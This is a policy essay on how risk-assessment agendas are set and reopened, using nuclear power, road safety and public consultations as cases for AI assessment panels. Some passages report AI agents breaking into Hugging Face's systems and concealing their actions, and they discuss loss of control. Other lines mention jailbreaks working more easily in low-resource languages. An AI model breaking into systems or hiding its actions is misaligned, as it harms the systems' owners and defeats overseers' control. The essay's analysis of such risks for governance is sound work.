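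Climate scientists could use the same temperature range for decades because carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way every year, but AI systems change within months. The *International AI Safety Report* changed its scope after one full edition. Early choices in AI assessments therefore have less time to become habits. However, if a government waits 15 years to return to an omitted risk, as officials did with human genetics, the important decisions may already have been made.

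Governments also had more leverage over biologists than they have over AI companies. Most of the scientists at Asilomar worked in universities and public institutes, and only a few came from companies such as General Electric and Merck. The NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold grants, but that threat would mean little to a company that raises billions from investors.

The participants at Asilomar also agreed to make safer strains of bacteria freely available. Other biologists could then test whether these weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory, and they proved hardier than their designers had believed. Outsiders can't run that kind of check on an AI model that a company hasn't released.

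## How settled agendas have been reopened

Officials kept asking about cancer and emissions for decades, but the first questions asked about a risk are sometimes replaced sooner. In the 1960s and 1970s, Americans changed what they asked about nuclear power and road deaths. Each change took about ten years and went against the wishes of a large industry.

### Nuclear power

For roughly 20 years after the Second World War, the main question in American nuclear policy was how to get reactors built. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction over "all bills, resolutions, and other matters" concerning nuclear power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. Critics who failed to persuade that committee could not take their case to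 another one.

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book on agendas, Baumgartner and Jones explain how they tracked the change that followed. For eight issues, including nuclear power, pesticides, tobacco and car safety, they coded press coverage, congressional records, directories of interest groups, share prices and regulatory data. They also collected "reality checks", figures on how bad the underlying problem was. If coverage turns hostile while the problem stays the same, the problem can't explain the change.

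*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) summarises research on how opponents reopened the US debate over nuclear power. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists used public hearings on reactor licences to raise doubts about safety. By the 1970s, negative articles about nuclear power had begun to outnumber positive ones. A 1969 law on environmental impacts let opponents sue, and judges applied it even to licensing decisions the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already made. State and local governments used planning laws to delay other plants. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, which argues for nuclear power, activists challenged 73% of the licence applications filed between 1970 and 1972. Congress split up the AEC in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977.

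By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, nuclear power already faced hostile coverage, lawsuits and a new regulator, and utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors. The accident is what most people remember, and it fixed in their minds an image that critics had spent ten years building.

The main rival explanation for the cancellations is financial. Construction costs rose in the 1970s while demand for electricity fell short of forecasts, and even the Heritage Foundation, which blames regulation most, mentions interest rates, recession and the oil crisis. The data on coverage and hearings can show that the agenda changed before the accident, but not how many reactors utilities would have built if the agenda hadn't changed.

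France offers a rough comparison. It cancelled only two plants and eventually got more than three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. French opponents faced a state-owned utility and a centralised government, so they had fewer places to take a complaint. But France also had little oil or gas of its own, which gave its governments another reason to keep building plants.

Changing the agenda also didn't undo what the industry had already built. Cairney points out that the public took about 20 years to recognise the drawbacks of nuclear power, and by then the policy was hard to reverse. The existing reactors went on supplying up to a fifth of American electricity. Nuclear power's image has since improved again, partly because of climate change. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor announced plans to restart it to power Microsoft's data centres.

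### Road safety

In 1965 about 47,000 people died on American roads. Carmakers and most officials blamed drivers, so the usual remedies were better driving lessons, stricter policing and safer roads. The design of cars got much less attention.

Evidence for a different view had existed since the 1940s. At Cornell University, Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, studied why some people live through crashes and falls that kill others. Researchers in this field distinguished the crash from a "second collision", in which the person hits the steering column or dashboard. They asked what causes the injury, whereas officials had asked what causes the crash. On this view, a padded dashboard could save lives even if nobody drove any better, and the carmaker was responsible for part of the harm.

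This research had little effect on federal law for about 20 years. In July 1965, General Motors executives told a Senate hearing led by Abraham Ribicoff that the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit. In November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of selling dangerously designed cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a Senate hearing. Both chambers of Congress passed a vehicle safety law unanimously that summer, and the government began to set standards for features such as seat belts and steering columns.

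No particular crash set this off. The nearest thing to a focusing event was a scandal over how a company had treated its critic. Ribicoff's hearings had begun before the scandal, and President Lyndon Johnson had already asked for a law, so the scandal probably strengthened the law and sped up its passage but didn't put the subject on the agenda.

Blame later moved partly back to drivers, so the new question had not replaced the old one. In 1974, after complaints from motorists, Congress stopped regulators from requiring cars that wouldn't start until the driver fastened a seat belt. In the 1980s campaigners drew attention to drunk driving, and states began to fine people for not wearing belts.

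### What did the work

Organised critics with expert allies were important to both changes, but they also needed somewhere to take their case. Opponents of nuclear power had the courts, licensing hearings and state governments, and Nader had a Senate subcommittee. New evidence mattered more for road safety, where researchers already had an alternative explanation of injuries, but that evidence still needed a political sponsor. The accident and the scandal both came too late to be the main cause.

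These are famous successes, so they can't show how often critics succeed. Baumgartner and Jones later addressed this problem by studying American federal budgets from 1947 to 2003, instead of picking issues that had changed. Cairney reports that they examined about 3,300 yearly changes in spending on particular programmes. Most were very small, but 75 were increases of more than 160%, far more than a bell curve would predict. Researchers have found the same general pattern in six other countries, including Britain, France and Germany.

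Seventy-five out of 3,300 is about 2.3%. If every programme had that chance of such a jump each year, about half would have at least one in 30 years (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5). The real chance must vary a lot, since a small programme can double or triple more easily than a large one. A jump in spending also doesn't prove that anybody changed the question. Still, the figures make permanent lock-in look unlikely as a general rule, though a question could easily last 30 years.

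### When a disaster changes an agenda

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm could follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials cannot prepare a response in private.

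Birkland found that the effect of a disaster depended heavily on who was ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes, and after a large one they told Congress how to reduce the damage from the next. No comparable group of specialists pressed for better hurricane policy, so discussion after a storm tended to be about relief. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska ended a deadlock of about 14 years over oil spill law, and Congress passed an act the following year. Three Mile Island had less effect of this kind because supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already organised and taken positions.

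This fits Kingdon's account, in which an advocate needs a proposal ready before a policy window opens. It also suggests that campaigners can do useful work in years when their issue gets little attention. Attention usually fades after a disaster, but Cairney explains that organisations governments create when attention is at its peak can last long afterwards.

Researchers can't see what Congress would have done without the *Exxon Valdez*, so the evidence is incomplete. Disasters that fit an existing campaign are also more likely to become famous, and those less useful to a campaign may be missing from the record.

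### The UN panel's first briefs

In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said it would issue briefs on "pressing issues as they arise" and listed topics including the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. Its first brief, on 21 September, instead dealt with AI agents, misalignment and loss of control, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The panel released it before editing was complete, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

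The incident clearly affected the timing. It probably had less effect on whether the panel would ever write about misalignment, since the July report already warned about agents that violate instructions. Baumgartner and Jones describe some crises as "dramatic symbols" of problems already gaining attention, and this incident seems to fit that description.

The event also fits Birkland's findings well. It was sudden and public, it alarmed people mainly because of what might follow, and specialists already had an explanation. In the announcement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Yoshua Bengio said people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, was capable enough to pursue it and met too few barriers. Researchers had warned about this combination for years, and Bengio thought it had now occurred outside a laboratory.

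The panel recognised that the incident could be interpreted in more than one way. It called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Security engineers might have put the neglected precautions in the title. Competition lawyers might have asked why one company could run such a test without outside approval. Salvaggio had accused the panel of leaving developers out of its definition of AI. Bengio at least brought them back into the discussion by questioning how companies train agents.

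The panel did not predict a severe loss of control over AI systems, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that they will stay controllable. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company could spread across borders.

The panel could still take up other subjects. On 20 November, UNIN, a UN innovation network, announced a brief on the skills, data and institutions that countries need to benefit from AI. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports the panel's finding that countries don't have to build frontier models to benefit, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Capacity-building was not on the July list either, though China had asked for it in February. No accident seems to have prompted this brief, so the panel can evidently take up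 a slow-moving problem when enough governments care about it.

### Risks that may never produce an event

Loss of control and cyberattacks can both produce near misses with a date and a victim. The public learns of harm from chatbots through individual deaths and court cases. Bias is harder to notice because each person sees only one decision, but investigators can sometimes present many decisions as a single event. Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm that took nationality into account. The parents had little success until journalists and members of parliament took up their cases. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

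Slow power concentration is the hardest case, because a ministry's growing dependence on one supplier gives journalists nothing to report on any particular day. The victims of gradual disempowerment might not even be able to say who caused it. A successful coup would be sudden and visible, but its leaders could then decide what the public discussed.

A smaller event touched on the subject in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute raised the question of who, if anyone, could overrule the head of a leading AI company. It got enormous coverage, yet Bengio and colleagues dropped market concentration from the safety report just over two years later, possibly because there were few specialists in this risk and they had no widely supported remedy, much as with Birkland's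 hurricanes.

Road safety suggests that undramatic risks can still get attention. Daily road deaths were as undramatic as a ministry's growing dependence on a supplier, and they became news only after hearings, a book and a company's misconduct. A whistleblower could have a similar effect by showing that an executive had secretly made an AI model loyal to its owner. But a panel that waits for such an event will cover questions about power late or not at all. To give slow risks a fair chance, it needs to choose its questions in a way that doesn't depend on events.

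### Collecting questions and voting on them

William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, developed one such method with colleagues. In 2006 they published *The identification of 100 ecological questions of high policy relevance in the UK*. Twenty-eight organisations involved in policy and ten academic institutions asked their people for questions, and at least 654 people contributed a total of 1,003. At a two-day workshop, participants cut the list to 100, with representatives of the policy organisations making the final choices. For a worldwide version in 2009, participants also voted by email before they met, and reduced 2,291 questions to 100.

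An AI panel could publish every question proposed to it as well as the final list, much as IPBES publishes the requests it receives. Readers could then see at what stage a question on power concentration was dropped.

The best evidence that such methods change the questions comes from medicine. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, brings patients and clinicians together to propose and rank research questions. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared 14 of these lists with registered clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. The comparison doesn't show, however, that anyone changed their trials after seeing the lists.

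Voting can also mislead. Suppose 100 people each vote for one question, and the top three go into a report. Forty care most about power concentration, but their votes split evenly between four wordings of the question, which get ten each. Cyberattacks get 25 votes, bias gets 20 and jobs get 15. No question about power reaches the top three, although more people cared about power than about anything else. Organisers can prevent this by merging similar questions before the vote, but this gives whoever merges them a lot of influence.

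The delay is modest, perhaps a few months to collect questions and two days for the workshop. Coherence is a bigger problem, because 100 popular questions don't form a chapter outline. Sutherland and colleagues also noticed that policymakers preferred broad questions, while scientists are often better at answering narrow ones.

Governments already have an informal way to send such a list to the UN panel. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", although no clause in its founding resolution lets them set any.

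### Keeping several framings open

A vote still ends with one list, and Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues that this is often the wrong aim for disputed technologies. In *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008), Stirling distinguishes appraisals that narrow a decision to one recommendation from those that show how the answer depends on the assumptions. Involving more people doesn't determine which kind an appraisal will be, since a citizens' panel can close a question down as firmly as a committee of experts.

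Stirling's own method, multicriteria mapping, works through interviews. Each participant considers the same basic options and can add others, then chooses the criteria for judging them. The participant scores every option on each criterion, once under favourable assumptions and once under unfavourable ones, and weights the criteria. The researcher then shows each person's ranking separately instead of averaging them. Stirling and Sue Mayer used the method in the late 1990s with 12 people who held very different views on genetically modified crops. The interviews covered organic farming and other alternatives as well as the modified crop, so nobody had to treat the crop's safety as the only issue.

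Research on geoengineering, meaning large-scale intervention in the climate, gives Stirling's argument some support. In *A review of climate geoengineering appraisals* (2012), Rob Bellamy and colleagues found that the results of earlier studies varied considerably, and that much of the variation came from choices of context and method that the writers usually hadn't made explicit. Most appraisals compared geoengineering proposals only with one another, ignoring other ways to tackle climate change, such as cutting emissions. A reader would learn which form of geoengineering looked best, but not whether any was better than building wind farms. Bellamy and colleagues thought that experts were settling too early on a few proposals, notably spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

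The following year, Bellamy and colleagues used multicriteria mapping with a small, varied group of participants to appraise emissions cuts alongside geoengineering. The particles, which had done well in several earlier appraisals, now did badly, and options for cutting emissions generally ranked higher. This is fairly direct evidence that a wider question can change the answer. But the participants and the method also changed, so the longer list of options may not explain all of the difference. Bellamy and colleagues also favoured Stirling's approach from the start.

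An AI panel could use a smaller version for a single incident. It might ask three small groups to write two pages each on the Hugging Face breach, one treating it as a security failure, one as misalignment and one as a problem of unchecked corporate power. The panel could print all three papers before giving its own view.

Multicriteria mapping requires hours of interviews with each person, which is manageable for 12 people but not for 195 governments. A more serious drawback is that it gives several answers to a minister who wanted one. Companies or governments that would prefer to do nothing can also pick whichever framing suits them, just as people who wanted to delay climate action could quote the low end of the temperature range. Stirling's approach therefore seems better suited to choosing questions than to reporting well-supported findings.

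### Asking the public

As Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024, the process behind the first safety report had no mechanism for considering the public's views. The British government had tried a much more open process in 2003, when it was deciding whether to allow commercial planting of genetically modified crops. The organisers of the debate, called *GM Nation?*, first held nine workshops, mostly with ordinary members of the public, to find out how people saw the issue before experts defined it for them. They used the results to write materials for hundreds of local meetings. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires.

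The workshops broadened the questions. People asked whether the food was safe, but also who would profit, whether anyone needed the crops, and whether they could trust the government and companies. The Asilomar organisers had left out most of these subjects in 1975.

The effect on the experts was much smaller. The government had ordered separate reviews of the science and the economics, but both came out in July 2003, the month the public debate ended, so the public's questions came too late to direct either. To avoid this, an AI panel would have to consult people before it settled its outline, which could easily add six months to a yearly report.

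Open meetings also attract people with strong views. The *GM Nation?* organisers ran separate discussions with 77 people chosen because they weren't already involved. At first, these people were less hostile to the crops than those who returned the questionnaires, but they became more worried as they learned more. An open website about AI could collect thousands of comments from people who already follow the extinction debate and very few from people whose benefits were stopped by an algorithm.

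### Published reasons and recorded dissent

Explaining an exclusion takes much less work. Assessment authors can list the subjects they considered, give a reason for leaving each one out and name any other body that covers it. The UN panel does part of this for military AI by quoting the sentence in the resolution that excludes it. Anyone who objects therefore knows to lobby the General Assembly, which can reconsider the panel's terms in 2027. Bengio and colleagues pointed to the UN panel's broader remit when they narrowed the safety report, and readers can check that the panel does cover bias and privacy.

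There is little evidence that publishing the reasons for setting a subject aside helps bring it back. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice explained why they moved discrimination off the main list of risks, and it never returned there despite detailed objections. Authors can also publish a respectable reason and withhold the real one. Still, publishing reasons takes only a page or two and almost no time, so it is hard to see a good excuse for not doing it.

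Recorded dissent lets one member object without blocking the others. The chair circulates a draft, seeks agreement and then prints any remaining disagreement with the name of the member who holds it. Ireland's recorded complaint about the tone of the 2024 interim report, for example, didn't slow publication. It doesn't seem to have changed the questions either, since both later editions kept their focus on risks. The UN panel's disclaimer is less informative because it omits who disagreed and about what.

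Publishing dissents with a report can keep other views available until better evidence arrives. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences released a report on the health effects of low radiation doses, then withdrew it because members disagreed. The 1980 version gave a compromise estimate of the cancer risk and included separate statements from the chairman, Edward Radford, who thought it too low, and Harald Rossi, who thought it too high. In 1990 a new committee, with longer records of atomic bomb survivors and better estimates of their doses, put the risk several times higher. The new data would probably have led to this result even without the dissents, but in the meantime officials who read the 1980 report could see that the compromise estimate wasn't the only serious one.

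This dispute was over the answer to a panel's question. Members dissent less often about the question itself, perhaps because people who join a panel have usually accepted its task. Too many dissents would also make a report confusing, and a company or government could use them to make strong evidence look doubtful.

### A broad report beside a narrow one

Organisers can also commission two assessments with different questions. Pouget and colleagues proposed this in August 2024, after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They thought a report only on the risks of advanced AI would seem to rank those risks above everything else. That would frustrate poorer countries, China and France, which worried more about missing out on the technology. Without their support, the findings might not lead to much action. But they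 expected a broad report to take longer and give governments "more surface area for disagreement". Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

The proposed solution was to split the work between two reports. The United Nations would produce a broad report on risks and benefits every few years, and governments would help shape it, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year, run by a permanent host such as the OECD. Governments might endorse the narrow report's questions but not its text. The two groups would share some experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

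Governments adopted only part of this. There is now a broad UN report and a narrow yearly one, but the UN panel also consists of independent scientists and reports every year, and governments do not approve its text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might weaken the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel's September brief makes the worry about risk content look less serious, at least for loss of control. The American vote against the panel's members suggests that the worry about legitimacy has some basis, although the United States might have objected to a government-led panel too.

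Having two reports has already given Bengio and colleagues a reason to narrow their questions. Narrowing them made the safety report more coherent, but it also made it easier for both reports to miss a subject, as they largely have with autonomous weapons and the political effects of market concentration.

The overlap in people has also gone further than the proposal required. Sharing experts helps two groups avoid duplicating work, but Bengio leads one report and co-chairs the other, so both groups may be slower to notice a risk he underrates. Pouget and colleagues also advised the UN not to rely too heavily on the narrow report as its source on advanced AI, because countries that felt left out might then reject the result.

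The two groups could reduce these problems by publishing a joint list of subjects each year, showing which report covers each one and which subjects neither covers. They would have to agree on the list before writing their outlines, and reaching agreement might take a few weeks. They could draw the subjects from an open collection like Sutherland's, so the list wouldn't be limited to risks they had already thought of.
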